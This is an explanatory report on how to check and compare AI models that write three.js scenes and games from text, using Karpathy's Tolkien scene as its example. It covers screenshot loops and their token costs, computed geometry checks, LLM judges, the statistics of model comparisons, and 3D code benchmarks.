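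A geometric workspace outside the model's own text can make its layouts much more accurate. *The Missing Root* (2026) describes a model that places objects in such a workspace and inspects them before answering. It satisfied every stated relation in 99% to 100% of 200 layout problems, even with objects it hadn't trained on. Each problem had only three or four relations, far fewer than a party scene. A model writing three.js also has a workspace of a sort, because the program stores every object's position and can output it exactly.

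The low scores in these studies of spatial reasoning came from models much weaker than Opus 5, so they don't measure how well it reasons about space. The studies do show that a model can have some of the skills this task needs without the others: knowing what a place usually contains, knowing the commands, and calculating exact positions. Karpathy's scene is good evidence that Opus 5 has the first two, but the scene's floating windows leave more doubt about the third.

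A tester could check that doubt by asking for the same scene with z pointing up instead of y, which three.js has a setting for. Its built-in cylinders would still point along y, so the model would have to rotate every tree trunk and cylindrical table leg. If it relied mainly on memorized three.js code, some of the trees at Bilbo's party would probably be lying on their sides.

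## How the model checks its scene through screenshots

Karpathy ended his post with a weakness he thinks worlds and games expose in these models. He wrote that LLMs can't easily audit this kind of work because they can't efficiently and natively perceive video or play the games they make. Opus 5 had to rely on many screenshots instead, according to InternetUA.

Three.js gives no error when a window hangs a metre in front of a wall, so somebody has to look at the scene to catch the mistake. Models get much better feedback on ordinary code. For example, an automatic test can check whether a function that adds up a bill returns the right total.

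### The screenshot loop

The harness opens the scene in a browser that it controls through a tool such as Playwright. It moves the scene to a chosen moment, saves a picture and sends that to the model as an image. In an illustrative version, the commands are:

```js
await page.goto("http://localhost:8000");
await page.evaluate(() => window.showAt(13));  // jump to 13 seconds
await page.screenshot({ path: "at-13s.png" });
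```

The model has to write `showAt` into the scene for its own use. This is easy if the code calculates every position from the clock, as in the earlier rule for fading Bilbo out, because `showAt` only has to set the time to 13 seconds and draw once. If the code instead moves each object a little at every redraw, the harness has to play the scene from the start to reach that moment.

The model then inspects the still and has to trace any fault to a line of code, which is hard because the picture doesn't show the coordinates used in the code. Three.js has a raycaster that can help by sending a line from the camera through a chosen point in the picture and listing the objects along it. The model has to give that point accurately, and Anthropic recommends shrinking large images before sending them so that Claude's coordinates match the developer's picture. After changing the code, the model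 captures the same moment from the same camera to see whether the change worked.

The published log of Willison's raccoon game shows Fable 5 checking its work through screenshots. After adding a guard dog, it wrote a test that placed the raccoon six units from the dog and waited two seconds. The test then read the dog's position and the state of the game, waited three more seconds, read them again and took a screenshot. Earlier, screenshots at phone width had shown that the raccoon was invisible, and the model fixed the problem.

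A programmer working on shadows in another graphics system had similar success. He gave a model screenshots in which shadows were detached from their objects and dark speckles covered the surfaces. The model corrected both, then cut more than 1,500 lines of shader code to about 350. Both are well-known faults with standard fixes, so they were probably easier to trace from the screenshots to the code than a badly placed window would be.

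### What a still shows and what it hides

A screenshot can show floating parts, missing objects and bad framing if the camera is well placed. The misplaced window in the earlier example looks almost right from the front, and the gap is visible only from the side. A model that checks Bilbo's house only from the front could therefore miss the gap no matter how many screenshots it takes.

Faults of motion are harder to see in screenshots. If a guest jerks across the lawn, every still may show him in a reasonable place. If an arm passes through a table for a fifth of a second, only a still taken then will show it. If Bilbo vanishes two seconds before the narrator mentions it, the picture looks correct because it has no sound. Screenshots don't show poor controls at all, such as a left key that turns the player right.

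The model may miss even an obvious fault. In the raccoon game that GPT-5.6 Sol made from the same prompt, a bug enlarged one of each raccoon's eyeballs into a giant black sphere over its head. Willison reports that Codex reviewed screenshots during development and missed it. He asked why the raccoons had huge black spheres on them, then told the model to fix the bug, and it did. Since the model was able to fix the bug, the failure was in looking at the picture or in recognizing that something was wrong.

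### How often a brief fault escapes

Suppose a scene lasts 90 seconds and something is wrong for one second of it. A still taken at a random moment misses the fault 89 times out of 90. The chance that 30 such stills all miss it is:

(89/90)³⁰ ≈ 0.715

The model therefore misses the fault about 71.5% of the time. Spacing the stills evenly helps only slightly, because with three seconds between stills, the model misses a one-second fault two times out of three. To be certain of catching it, the model needs one still per second.

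Each screenshot uses part of the token budget. Anthropic's reference code counts one token for every patch of 28 by 28 pixels, rounding up in each direction. A 1280 by 720 screenshot is 46 patches wide and 26 high, so it uses 1,196 tokens. A full-HD screenshot (1920 by 1080) uses 2,691 tokens on Claude models that accept high-resolution images. Other Claude models shrink it to at most 1,568 tokens.

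At the smaller size, denser sampling of the 90-second scene would cost:

| Stills | Chance of missing a one-second fault | Tokens | Share of a million-token budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 at random times | 71.5% | 35,880 | 3.6% |
| 30 evenly spaced | 66.7% | 35,880 | 3.6% |
| 90, one per second | 0% | 107,640 | 10.8% |
| 269 at random times | just under 5% | 321,724 | 32.2% |
| 900, ten per second | 0% | 1,076,400 | 107.6% |
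| 5,400, every picture at 60 per second | 0% | 6,458,400 | 645.8% |

These chances assume that the model recognizes the fault whenever a still contains it, which the black spheres make doubtful.

Inspecting the whole scene once at one still per second would cost about 54 cents at Opus 5's input price, but it would use more tokens than writing the 5,500 lines of code once. Nine inspections would leave about 31,000 tokens of Karpathy's budget, which isn't enough to write the program. To be sure of catching a fault that lasts a tenth of a second, the model would need ten stills per second, and a single inspection at that rate would exceed the budget.

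The bill also depends on how many stills the model requests at a time. One commenter on Karpathy's post guessed that the cost of viewing a scene this way grows with the square of the scene's length. That is roughly right if the model requests one still at a time, because the harness resends all the earlier ones with each request. Over 90 requests, the model would reread old stills 4,005 times in total, which comes to about 4.8 million tokens. This would add about $2.40 at the cached price, although Anthropic's budget countdown would not include the reread tokens. Sending the stills together avoids most of the extra charge.

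### Glaser's agentic pelican

Repeatedly checking a picture doesn't necessarily improve it. Robert Glaser (2025), in *Agentic Pelican on a Bicycle*, added a screenshot loop to Willison's pelican test. Each model had to convert its SVG to an image with Chrome's developer tools, look at the image, improve the drawing, and repeat until it judged the drawing good enough. Glaser gave all the models the same conversion tool so that differences in rendering wouldn't affect the result. He didn't tell them what to improve, because he wanted to see what they would fix.

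He published the experiment in November 2025. A few days later he added GPT-5.1, for a total of seven models, one of them at two effort levels.

| Model | Rounds | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4 | A chain from the pedals to the rear wheel, more spokes, better proportions, arms on the handlebars |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | Cleaner curves, shadows, better spokes and handlebars |
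| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6 | Proper legs and feet, but no dramatic improvement |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 5 | Better proportions and clearer shapes |
| GPT-5-Codex, medium effort | 5 | More layers on a bird that was already hard to recognize |
| GPT-5.1, low effort | 3 | A glow around the sun, with the bicycle still broken |
| GPT-5.1, high effort | 3 | More spokes, clouds, a smile, and an attempt to move the legs and pedals |
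| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 | A new pose and a new arrangement of bird and bicycle |

Opus made the most useful changes, adding a chain and a pair of arms to connect parts of the drawing that belong together. Most of the other models added detail but kept the composition of their first attempt. GPT-5-Codex did worse because it treated a more complicated picture as a better one. Only Gemini substantially rearranged its drawing.

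Willison (2025) agreed with Glaser that the first round had largely fixed the composition. He had tried something similar before GPT-5 launched that August and was surprised by how little the drawings improved.

A likely reason is that rearranging a drawing takes many more changes than adding to it. Adding a cloud takes a few new shapes in an empty part of the page, whereas moving the pelican means recalculating everything attached to it. Similarly, in three.js a model can add another lantern in one line but can't easily turn the whole party to face Bilbo.

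This experiment was small, with one run per model and only Glaser judging the results. It also didn't test models revising their drawings the same number of times without seeing them, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the screenshots. The models are now a year old, too. Still, a tester repeating Karpathy's task should save the first working version and compare it with the last. If the two have the same layout, the two hours of checking mostly went into details.

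### When the model fixes one fault and stops

Glaser's prompt told the models to keep going. Without such an instruction, a model may stop much sooner. A developer making a game with PixiJS, a 2D graphics library, found that Opus could take and understand screenshots, although it was slow. But it would find one bug, fix it and end the session. The developer admired this discipline for web apps but considered it the worst possible habit for a game, where several systems have to be adjusted together to produce one effect.

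The model could identify the other problems too, so the developer didn't blame its vision. The model had stopped after the first repair. A model that had learned mainly from bug reports could easily behave this way, because a bug report usually describes one fault and is closed once that fault is fixed.

Asking for more rounds only partly solves the problem, as GPT-5.1's glowing sun and broken bicycle show. A better instruction is to inspect a whole set of stills and list every fault before changing any code, then repair the worst ones and inspect the whole set again. The second inspection matters because repairs can cause new faults. Another user spent weeks refining a simple game and found that each change he asked for broke something else.

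### Choosing better stills

A model that has written the animation can find the time of each event in its code, so it doesn't need to sample at random. If the scene has 12 events, such as Bilbo's disappearance or a cut to the treasure, taking one still just before each event, one in the middle and one just after gives 36 stills, which use 43,056 tokens. These are more likely than random stills to catch a bad transition, because the model takes them where the code changes something. They would miss an error between two events, such as a guest walking through a table.

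To test the guard dog, Fable 5 staged an encounter that might not occur for a long time in ordinary play and took a screenshot. The screenshot shows the game's "busted" message, as the model intended. It also shows the raccoon's body overlapping the dog's, which a screenshot taken elsewhere in the yard would not have shown.

A contact sheet, which combines many small stills into one picture, reduces token use further. A four-by-four grid of stills fits into a picture of 1280 by 720 pixels, which takes 1,196 tokens, the same as one full-size still. At one still per second, six sheets cover the 90-second scene in 7,176 tokens, a fifteenth of what separate full-size stills would take.

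The saving comes from throwing away detail. Each still in the grid is a quarter as wide and a quarter as high, so a gap of 20 pixels beside a window shrinks to 5. A model might overlook that gap, but it would have a good chance of noticing that Bilbo is missing from three stills in a row. Neighbouring stills also give some idea of movement. The model should scan the contact sheets for anything odd and then capture those moments at full size.

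### Checking positions instead of pictures

One commenter argued that a model hardly needs screenshots if it can get an exact description of the scene from its engine. He thought this was why models do fairly well with engineering programs such as OpenSCAD and FreeCAD, whose strict rules determine what each object looks like. In three.js, the model can likewise write code that measures a gap between objects from their stored positions, instead of looking for it in a screenshot.

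Take the earlier dome of turf, with a radius of 5 units, and the window wrongly placed at (0, 3, 5). Its distance from the centre of the dome is:

√(0² + 3² + 5²) ≈ 5.83

This is 0.83 more than the radius, so the window is floating. The correct position, (0, 3, 4), gives exactly 5. The program can run this check on every window and print only the ones that fail, using perhaps 20 tokens for each, while a still uses 1,196 tokens and may be taken from the wrong angle.

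The checks have to use the objects' actual shapes, though. Testing whether the boxes around two objects touch is easy in Three.js, but it would miss the faulty window. The box around the dome reaches 5 units forward at every height, including the empty space above the sloping turf, so the window touches it and passes the test. It is more reliable to send a ray back from the window and measure the distance to the turf, which here is one unit.

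Computed checks are most useful for motion, because the program can examine every moment without showing the model any pictures. A guest walking at 1.2 metres per second moves 2 centimetres between pictures at 60 per second, so code that flags any guest who moves more than 20 centimetres in one step will find sudden jumps that no still would reveal. Checking 100 objects at all 5,400 moments of the scene means testing 540,000 positions, which is a small job for a computer. The same pass can test whether an arm has entered a table and whether Bilbo fades when the narrator says he does.

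In the raccoon games, a list of object sizes would have revealed GPT-5.6 Sol's giant eyeballs at once. But Fable 5's game had a bug that drew the picture at twice its proper size on real phones, and no measurement inside the 3D scene would have found it, because the objects were where they belonged. The model's tests at desktop settings also missed it.

A check can also repeat the model's misunderstanding. If the model misreads Bilbo's disappearance as magical, it will write a test to confirm that he turns transparent on time, and the test will pass. Computed checks can replace many of the screenshots a model takes to look for gaps and collisions, but the model still needs pictures to judge the lighting, or whether a green dome with holes looks like a house.

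### A separate critic

A separate critic, as in Shumer's loop, addresses the tendency to stop after one repair, because the session that made the repair no longer decides whether the job is finished. The critic also starts without the builder's conversation, so it may be less likely to see what the builder meant to draw instead of what the screenshot shows.

However, 新智元 lists screenshots among the loop's requirements, and a critic that judges an animation from the same kind of stills will miss most of the same jerks and timing errors. Adding sessions doesn't guarantee that one of them will notice a glaring fault either, since GPT-5.6 Sol also had sub-agents when it left the black spheres in the raccoon game.

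Willison's question, which named the spheres, finally helped there. A critic might do better if asked specific questions, such as whether anything in the still is much too large or touches nothing, than if asked for a general opinion. It could also be given the results of the position checks along with the pictures.

### Models that take in video

Claude can't take video as input. Google Cloud lists text, code, images and documents as inputs for Claude Opus 4.7, which came out in April. Stream's *Visual Intelligence in Claude*, a developer guide with examples for Opus 5.5, notes that Claude reads only the first frame of a GIF, so sending the scene as an animated image doesn't work either. A Qwen model that one programmer runs on his own computer has the same difficulty. It can record its 3D scene as a video for him, but has to go back to screenshots to see what it made.

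Some other companies' systems do accept video. Google's Gemini models have done so since 2024. OpenAI lets people upload video files to ChatGPT, but warns that it may misinterpret the sound and may not analyse the entire video. ChatGPT could therefore miss a fault that appears for only one second of a 90-second scene.

A model that accepts video files may also not receive every frame. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says its Nova 2 Lite model samples one frame per second from videos of up to 16 minutes. At that rate, the sample would include a one-second fault but miss a quarter-second fault three times out of four. If the video ran at 60 frames per second, the model would receive only one frame in sixty.

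Nova also squeezes every frame into a square of 672 by 672 pixels. This shrinks a widescreen picture's width much more than its height, so a round window comes out a little over half as wide as it is tall. A reviewer that didn't allow for this might report that Bilbo's round windows were too narrow.

Karpathy said that LLMs can't perceive video "efficiently and natively", and these limits support his point about efficiency even for models that accept video. A video-capable model could still be a useful reviewer for a scene that Claude has built. It would receive the frames in order without Claude having to choose them, and might process the narration too. If a tester allows this in a comparison, every model should have the same reviewer, because a scene's smooth motion may otherwise be due to a rival company's model.

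### Letting an agent play the game

A world that someone can walk around in needs another kind of check, because its faults may depend on what the player does. In Willison's log, Fable 5 ran automated playthroughs of its raccoon game and found that the star rating on the winning screen was covering the whole page. The layer silently blocked every tap on the button for the next night, though the button would have looked fine in a screenshot.

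To test the dog in an automated playthrough, Fable 5 used a command to move the raccoon instantly to the right place, then read the result from the game's internal data. This showed whether the dog gives chase, but not whether a player can steer the raccoon away in time. The model couldn't react quickly enough to find that out by playing normally, because it needs several seconds to examine each screenshot.

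METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, avoided the problem in a test of whether models can build video games. Its researcher chose two turn-based games that convey most of their information in text and don't depend on reaction times or movement on the screen, and he asked only for versions that run in a text window. A model can play such a game at its own pace and read every result exactly. This makes the test a cleaner measure of programming, but it leaves out the ability that Karpathy found lacking.

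Random play can find faults with fewer tokens. It is a form of fuzzing, in which programmers feed a program many random inputs and watch for failures. Dan Luu reports in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* that people who tried his approach to fuzzing immediately found bugs in their software, including some that Claude or Codex had missed when asked to look for bugs. In a 3D world, a test program could press random keys for hours and report whenever the player falls through the floor or gets stuck in a wall. The model would use tokens only to write the test's rules and read the failures.

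None of these checks measures whether the game is worth playing. Fable 5 reported that the raccoon game was finished after its playthroughs succeeded on three screen shapes. Willison found the game very easy and rather boring, partly because each night has a fixed length and a player who has collected everything can only wait for dawn. That night would still pass an automated test. A model could have the test record how long the player has nothing to do, but it would first have to treat waiting as a fault.

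By October, models had become better at this even though they couldn't watch themselves play. Willison himself played one of his games, found it lacking, and told Claude Opus 5.5 to make it "a LOT more fun", which it did. He had made four games he enjoyed in a few weeks, and he credits the model with better game design.

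## Judging the scenes and comparing models

A scene that passes all of the model's own checks can still be dull or wrong, so somebody has to watch it and judge it. Most public verdicts on Karpathy's scene were based on one or two details, such as the fluttering cubes or the floating windows. A list of things to look for makes different people's verdicts easier to compare.

### A checklist for one scene

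The tester can give each mark 0, 1 or 2 points, for failing, partly working or working.

| Mark | What earns 2 points | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Every person, place and event in the text appears, in the right relation to the others | List them from the text before the first viewing |
| Objects | Everything is complete and touches what it should touch | Pause and look from the front, the side and above |
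| Motion | Nothing jumps, or passes through something solid | Watch once with the sound off |
| Camera | Each important thing is in view long enough to recognize | Ask someone who hasn't read the text what happened |
| Timing | Events happen as the narrator mentions them | Write down both times and look for gaps of over a second |
| Invention | Additions fit the text | List them all and mark any that contradict it |
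| Smoothness | The page loads without errors and doesn't stutter | Read the frame rate in the browser's developer tools and name the computer |

Karpathy's scene does fairly well on fidelity, since the party, the treasure, the disappearance and the return are all there. It gets 1 at most for objects because of the windows. The ring is an invention but doesn't contradict the passage. The cubes are harder to mark because they could be badly made bees or good confetti. Anyone can mark the camera, timing and smoothness by running the public source code.

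It's better to report the seven marks separately than to add them up. A scene with 0 for fidelity and 2 for everything else would get 12 points out of 14, even though it depicts the wrong story.

#### Bilbo's disappearance

One careful viewer could give Bilbo's magical disappearance a 0 and another could give it a 2. On the ordinary reading of the passage, he left home and came back, so the magic is an error. Those who defend the magic see it as a joke about how baffled the neighbours were.

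The treasure partly supports the defenders, because it is also village gossip in the book and the scene shows it. Acting out whatever the village believes would be a consistent and rather funny idea for a film. But a model that doesn't separate rumour from fact could produce exactly the same images.

The log of the run could help decide between these explanations. If the log shows that the model planned a joke before it wrote the code, that would be good evidence for the comic reading. An explanation it gave afterwards would be much weaker evidence, because a model can justify almost anything when asked. A tester could also reword the passage so that Bilbo walks out of his door one morning and comes home years later. If he still fades from view, the model wasn't making a pun on "disappearance".

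Without that evidence, 1 point seems fair, because the scene includes the event but the way it happens is probably a mistake. When comparing models, the tester should also check whether a score of 0 or 2 would change the winner.

### Why one scene per model says little

A model chooses its tokens partly at random, so the same prompt produces a different program each time. Early choices also limit later ones. If the model starts with a huge hill, it has to place the tables, the guests and the camera around that hill for the next two hours. One critic of Karpathy's post compared ranking models by single scenes to calling one die better than another because it rolled a six first.

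Nobody seems to have published repeated runs of Karpathy's task, so we don't know how much the results vary from run to run. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) gives some idea from a different kind of task, answering questions about scientific images. It ran each of 161 tasks three times. The leading model, Gemini 4 Carbon, was right all three times on 103 tasks (64%). Models that solved similar numbers of tasks at least once differed much more in how consistently they solved them.

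Two models' best 3D scenes could be equally good even if one model produces scenes of that quality far more often. People who post demonstrations usually show a good one, and Karpathy didn't say whether he had made other scenes.

The judge's verdict can also vary on parts of a scene that haven't changed. Bakshi removed some features from a three.js island and had AI models grade it again. Of 32 unchanged items, 7 got a different verdict the second time.

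### How many wins are enough?

Suppose viewers compare ten pairs of scenes, each with one scene from model A and one from model B, without knowing which model made which. Every scene comes from a fresh run. If the models are equally good, each comparison is like a coin toss, so all 1,024 possible sequences of results are equally likely.

Model A wins exactly eight times in 45 of those sequences, nine times in 10 and ten times in 1. That makes 56 sequences with at least eight wins. Model B could just as easily have come out ahead, so the two-sided probability counts both possibilities:

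2 × 56 / 1,024 ≈ 10.9%

Eight wins out of ten would therefore happen by chance about 11% of the time.

| Wins out of 10 | Two-sided probability of a result at least this lopsided |
|---|---|
| 7 | 34.4% |
| 8 | 10.9% |
| 9 | 2.1% |
| 10 | 0.2% |

By the usual 5% standard, a model needs at least nine wins out of ten. But a test with only ten pairs will often miss a real difference. If A's scene is better in 70% of such pairs, A will win nine or more out of ten only 15% of the time. With 30 pairs, A needs at least 21 wins and will get them 59% of the time. That test requires 60 scenes, which would cost up to $600 at Karpathy's limit.

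#### A cheaper ranking

If one model is much better, ranking the scenes can show it with fewer runs. The tester makes four scenes with each model, shuffles them, and has a viewer rank all eight without knowing which model made each one. There are 70 ways to divide eight places evenly between two models, and one model takes all of the top four in only two of them. If the models were equal, this would happen by chance 2.9% of the time.

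Eight scenes cost up to $80. With separate pairs, one model would have to win at least six in a row, which takes twelve scenes, before the probability of getting such a result by chance falls below 5%. The ranking won't detect small differences either, but those may not matter to someone choosing between two models.

#### More votes don't replace more runs

If 1,000 people vote on a single pair of scenes and 800 prefer model A's, that is overwhelming evidence that people like that scene better, but weak evidence that A is the better model. Two equally good models will rarely produce equally good scenes, so one scene would probably win anyway, and half the time it would be A's. Another 10,000 votes on the same pair wouldn't tell us much more about which model is better.

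Spreading the 1,000 votes over 30 pairs of scenes from independent runs would be much better. The tester should then count the pairs each model won, instead of treating 1,000 votes as 1,000 runs. If every scene comes from Tolkien's opening, this still only compares the models on that passage.

### Gally's 30 prompts

Tom Gally extended the pelican test by varying the subject. He had Claude help him write more prompts in which one thing does something to another, then ran 30 of them, including an octopus operating a pipe organ and a starfish driving a bulldozer, on nine leading models (Willison, 2025, *LLM SVG Generation Benchmark*).

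Which model did best depended on the prompt. For a butterfly inspecting a steam engine, Willison thought Gemini 3 Pro drew the best engine and GLM-4.6 the second best, while DeepSeek drew a floating brown pill and a butterfly that was possibly on fire. For a sloth steering an excavator, Claude Sonnet 4.5 drew the best excavator, while Claude Opus 4.5 drew a blocky one and a sloth that was hard to recognize.

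Opus 4.5 was the newer and generally stronger of those two Claude models, so someone who had only tried the sloth would have ranked them in the wrong order. Willison thought the whole collection gave a really good indication of which models were best at SVG art, but by the following summer he no longer trusted drawing as a guide to a model's general quality.

Gally's grid has 270 drawings, which a viewer can browse in a few minutes. The same grid with Karpathy's task would cost up to $2,700, take 540 hours of model time, and take almost seven hours to watch if each scene lasted 90 seconds. AInauten's *Show HN* reports on a hobby project of a more manageable size, with nine models and three worlds built in three.js. AInauten still warns that one creator's polished demo is weak evidence without signs that others can reproduce it.

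With a small budget, trying several texts is usually better than repeating one text many times. A few repeats are still necessary to see how much of the difference between texts is luck.

### Impressions, votes, checklists and AI judges

There are four common ways to score such scenes.

| Method | Cost | Repeatability | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person's impression | A few minutes per scene | Low | The viewer's taste, and knowing which model made the scene |
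| Blind pairwise votes | Many viewers, who each watch two scenes | Good with enough votes and independent runs | Attractive scenes can win even if they ignore the text |
| Checklist | Time to write it, then several viewings per scene | Good for floating objects, poor for jokes | Only counts faults that its author thought of |
| LLM judge | Little human time once it works | Verdicts can change on regrading | Misses or invents details, and may favour related models |

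#### How people form impressions

Vibe tests are popular partly because people don't find benchmark scores convincing. For *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all of them technical, and analysed 40 public model comparisons. Of the volunteers, 82% said they had vibe-tested models, and 86% had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. Most people tried tasks from their own work or compared answers side by side.

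The researchers also tested how much personal prompts and tastes matter. They took 200 short programming problems and had an LLM judge compare pairs of models from the viewpoint of four imaginary users. With the original prompts, the judge playing a beginner preferred GPT-5.1 to the smaller GPT-OSS-20B in only 3% of comparisons. When another model rewrote the prompts to suit that beginner, GPT-5.1 won 77% of comparisons, compared with 6% when the rewrites were neutral.

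These users were simulated, so the exact percentages may not apply to real people. But if rewording a prompt can change which model wins on small programming problems, it could easily do so on a task as open-ended as Karpathy's. Nobody else has his original prompt, so a tester who invents the wording should write two or three versions and check whether the same model wins with each.

#### Turning votes into ratings

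Arenas, websites where people vote between anonymous results, usually turn the votes into Elo ratings, a system from chess. On the standard scale, the difference between two ratings predicts how often the higher-rated model wins:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference / 400))

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. At its release, Moonshot's Kimi K3 led the company's previous model, K2.6, by 732 points on an office-work test that Willison cites. By the same formula, K3 should win about 98.5% of their direct comparisons. A model gains more points for beating a higher-rated opponent than for beating a weak one, so it doesn't have to face every rival.

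Hiding the models' names prevents voters from favouring a company on purpose, but it doesn't make them compare the scene with the text. In the *LLM 3D Worlds Arena*, voters choose the world that feels "more complete, coherent, and worth exploring", so a beautiful world could win even if it left out half of what the prompt requested. For the Middle-earth test, voters should read the passage first and vote separately on fidelity and on which scene they prefer. Ratings are also relative, so a model can win with a broken scene if the other scene is worse.

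#### What LLM judges get wrong

LLM judges are attractive because they don't get bored, but they have much the same trouble with moving scenes as the models that build the scenes. Bakshi's visual judge reported vertical falling rain in one model's jungle, though no pixel had changed between the pictures. It also called pictures of the four seasons identical, though measurements showed that the colours had shifted.

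Judging the code instead causes different mistakes. Bakshi removed five features from an island but left code for four of them in the file, switched off or never called. A judge that only read the code gave credit for all four, awarding 5.44 of the 7.11 points the missing features had been worth. A judge that only saw screenshots awarded 1.67, and Bakshi's combination of both awarded 3.55.

Screenshots did best there because the features really were missing. On complete islands, fixed wide views missed small things such as animals and flowers. Across five models' islands, judging from the code and judging from the pictures gave different results for 115 of 365 required items. In 105 of those, the judge found code for something that no picture showed. Bakshi also reports that *WorldCoder-Bench* found almost no correlation between screenshot judging and whether three.js programs worked.

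Some benchmarks have an LLM judge score each result several times. *3DCodeVerse* (2026) has 100 prompts for three.js objects. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores each program three times using views from many angles, and a program that doesn't build gets zero. Averaging the three scores reduces random variation in the judge, but it doesn't correct a consistent bias, such as overrating shiny surfaces.

Judges can also prefer work from their own family of models. In *Frontier3DBench*, Lin and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra both as a contestant and as a judge of the rendered pictures. They hid the contestants' names, but a model could still favour a style like its own. Astra had also helped to write the task instructions. It finished second overall, behind another OpenAI model. This ranking doesn't show whether the judging was biased, but using a judge from a company with no model in the comparison would have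 removed the doubt. Bakshi's judges came from the same developer as Gemini 3.1 Pro, but that model finished last, so any favouritism didn't make it win.

An LLM judge is more useful when it answers narrow questions from a checklist than when it gives a score out of ten. The tester can also use Bakshi's method of deliberately damaging a good scene, for example by moving one window a metre from the wall. If the judge's mark for objects doesn't fall, its other marks for objects aren't very reliable.

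### Benchmarks and arenas for 3D code

The benchmark closest to Karpathy's task is AA-3D, which Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* lists as new. Models work as agents to turn a written brief into a three.js scene, and blind pairwise votes determine their Elo ratings. They all use the same harness, Stirrup, and have no internet access. The benchmark removes two of the uncertainties in Karpathy's run, the prompt and the harness, though a brief written for a test may leave less to interpret than a literary passage.

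Two benchmarks from this autumn publish detailed scores. In *WorldBench*, Bakshi's floating island can earn up to 280 points. Half the credit for a typical item depends on the code and half on what the pictures show. The overall score in *Frontier3DBench* gives 30% of the weight to objects, 30% to scenes and 40% to interactive worlds. The five highest scores in each category were:

| Place | *WorldBench*, out of 280 | *Frontier3DBench* overall, out of 100 | Its scenes from text | Its interactive worlds |
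|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Fable 5.1, 210.8 | GPT-6.1 Sol, 66.0 | GPT-6.1 Sol, 79.9 | GPT-6 Astra, 61.3 |
| 2 | GPT-6 Astra, 199.7 | GPT-6 Astra, 63.9 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 77.0 | GPT-6.1 Sol, 58.9 |
| 3 | Kimi K3, 191.4 | Claude Opus 5.5, 62.3 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 76.4 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58.2 |
| 4 | Grok 4.7, 187.8 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 57.5 | GPT-6 Astra, 74.7 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 49.7 |
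| 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 149.0 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 56.0 | Claude Opus 5.5, 73.3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 49.3 |

The scenes from text are the most relevant part of *Frontier3DBench* for Karpathy's test, although the models build them in Blender. Opus 5.5 came third overall but fifth on these scenes, behind models from Moonshot and DeepSeek, so the overall score would be a poor way to choose a model for this job. Small differences on *WorldBench* mean little because it graded one island per model, and Bakshi treats Kimi K3 and Grok 4.7 as tied.

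The interactive worlds are scored more strictly. A separate program moves a character through each world and checks whether the character can finish the whole activity without teleporting or resetting.

The best-known ranking for web pages comes from Arena, which collects votes on work by anonymous models. In July, Willison reported that Kimi K3 had passed Fable 5 to lead Arena's ranking for frontend code, the part of a website that users see. On *Frontier3DBench* in November, K3 came seventh of 11. The two results don't conflict, because newer models had appeared in between and a good web page requires different skills from a good 3D world. Arena added K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, to its web development ranking on 23 October, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

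The *LLM 3D Worlds Arena* compares 3D worlds directly, but it had only 25 guest votes in November, so its ranking is still almost meaningless. Its entries don't have to be programs, because it also accepts formats such as Gaussian splats, which store a scene as a cloud of coloured blobs.

People have mostly compared models' games through informal contests. Kobsik reports that in the summer people settled on cloning Minecraft from a single prompt as a stress test. A group called atomic.chat gave four models the same three physics scenes, including a tornado crossing a field and a wrecking ball hitting an apartment block. By its account, only Opus 5 handled all three convincingly. Using the same prompts makes this fairer than comparing unrelated demos, but without a rating scale, the result depends on what atomic.chat found convincing.

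### Reruns of Karpathy's task

As of early December, nobody appears to have published a rerun of Karpathy's task on a later model. In August, one user tried the same idea, and a commenter thought the result was similar to Karpathy's or better. The user who tried *Neuromancer* also used Opus 5. The underwater world that Fable 5.2 made in November is a different task with a much longer prompt, so it can't show how much models have improved at Karpathy's task.

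Karpathy's published scene can't serve as a baseline without his prompt and harness. To measure the improvement, someone would have to write a new prompt and run both Opus 5 and the newer model on it several times each, with the same harness. If the newer model is Opus 5.5, the eight-scene ranking would do this for at most $80 with a $10 limit on each run.

### Is the test worth running?

Supporters of Karpathy's test argue that a new benchmark should start with awful results, because that leaves room to measure progress. His scene is poor enough to leave that room, but it isn't clear for how long. Models' pelican drawings went from bad to good in about 16 months, though models have more to get right in an animated story. The low scores for coordinated activities in *Frontier3DBench* suggest that playable worlds will stay difficult for longer than films.

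A model is also unlikely to pass the test by accident when a person judges the scene on screen. An early version of Bakshi's grader searched the code for keywords, and it scored a one-line file that only listed words such as "pine" and "lava" as highly as every real 3D world. A person viewing that file's output would have seen nothing. Viewers also don't need to know any programming to judge a scene.

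Critics reply that an animated scene takes far longer to judge than a drawing of a pelican. One expected people to end up comparing screenshots, which would leave out the motion and timing that make this test different.

Another critic thought the task was mainly good for getting attention on X, where video and 3D animation do well. He recommended running models on records of one's own past work and comparing their cost, quality and speed. That is a better way to choose a model for a job, and the respondents in Itzhak and colleagues' survey already do something similar when they test models on their own tasks.

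The objection is less persuasive to people who want to know what models can do at all, because records of past work don't include jobs that nobody would have paid a person to do. Karpathy's test can reveal a new ability before anyone has a use for it. One good scene is enough for that, provided the tester says how many attempts it took. Showing that one model is better than another takes the repeated runs and blind comparisons. These cost $80 to $600 for each pair of models, so few hobbyists will pay for them every time a new model comes out.

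## From a test scene to game worlds on demand

Karpathy saw the Tolkien scene as both a test and an early example of something people might want. He reasoned that if a model has the patience to do work nobody would do by hand, and can do it nearly for free, people could ask for a world made for one person on one occasion. The Decoder reports that he imagined users entering these worlds as side characters or protagonists. His example was a short-lived *Grand Theft Auto* set in whatever world the player chose.

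Karpathy had made a similar argument about ordinary software in a June post that Willison (2026) quoted. He wrote that working software "increasingly comes out on a tap", so he could ask for apps with a single use, and his demand for software was growing. He attributed this to the Jevons paradox, in which people may use so much more of something when it becomes cheaper to use that total consumption rises.

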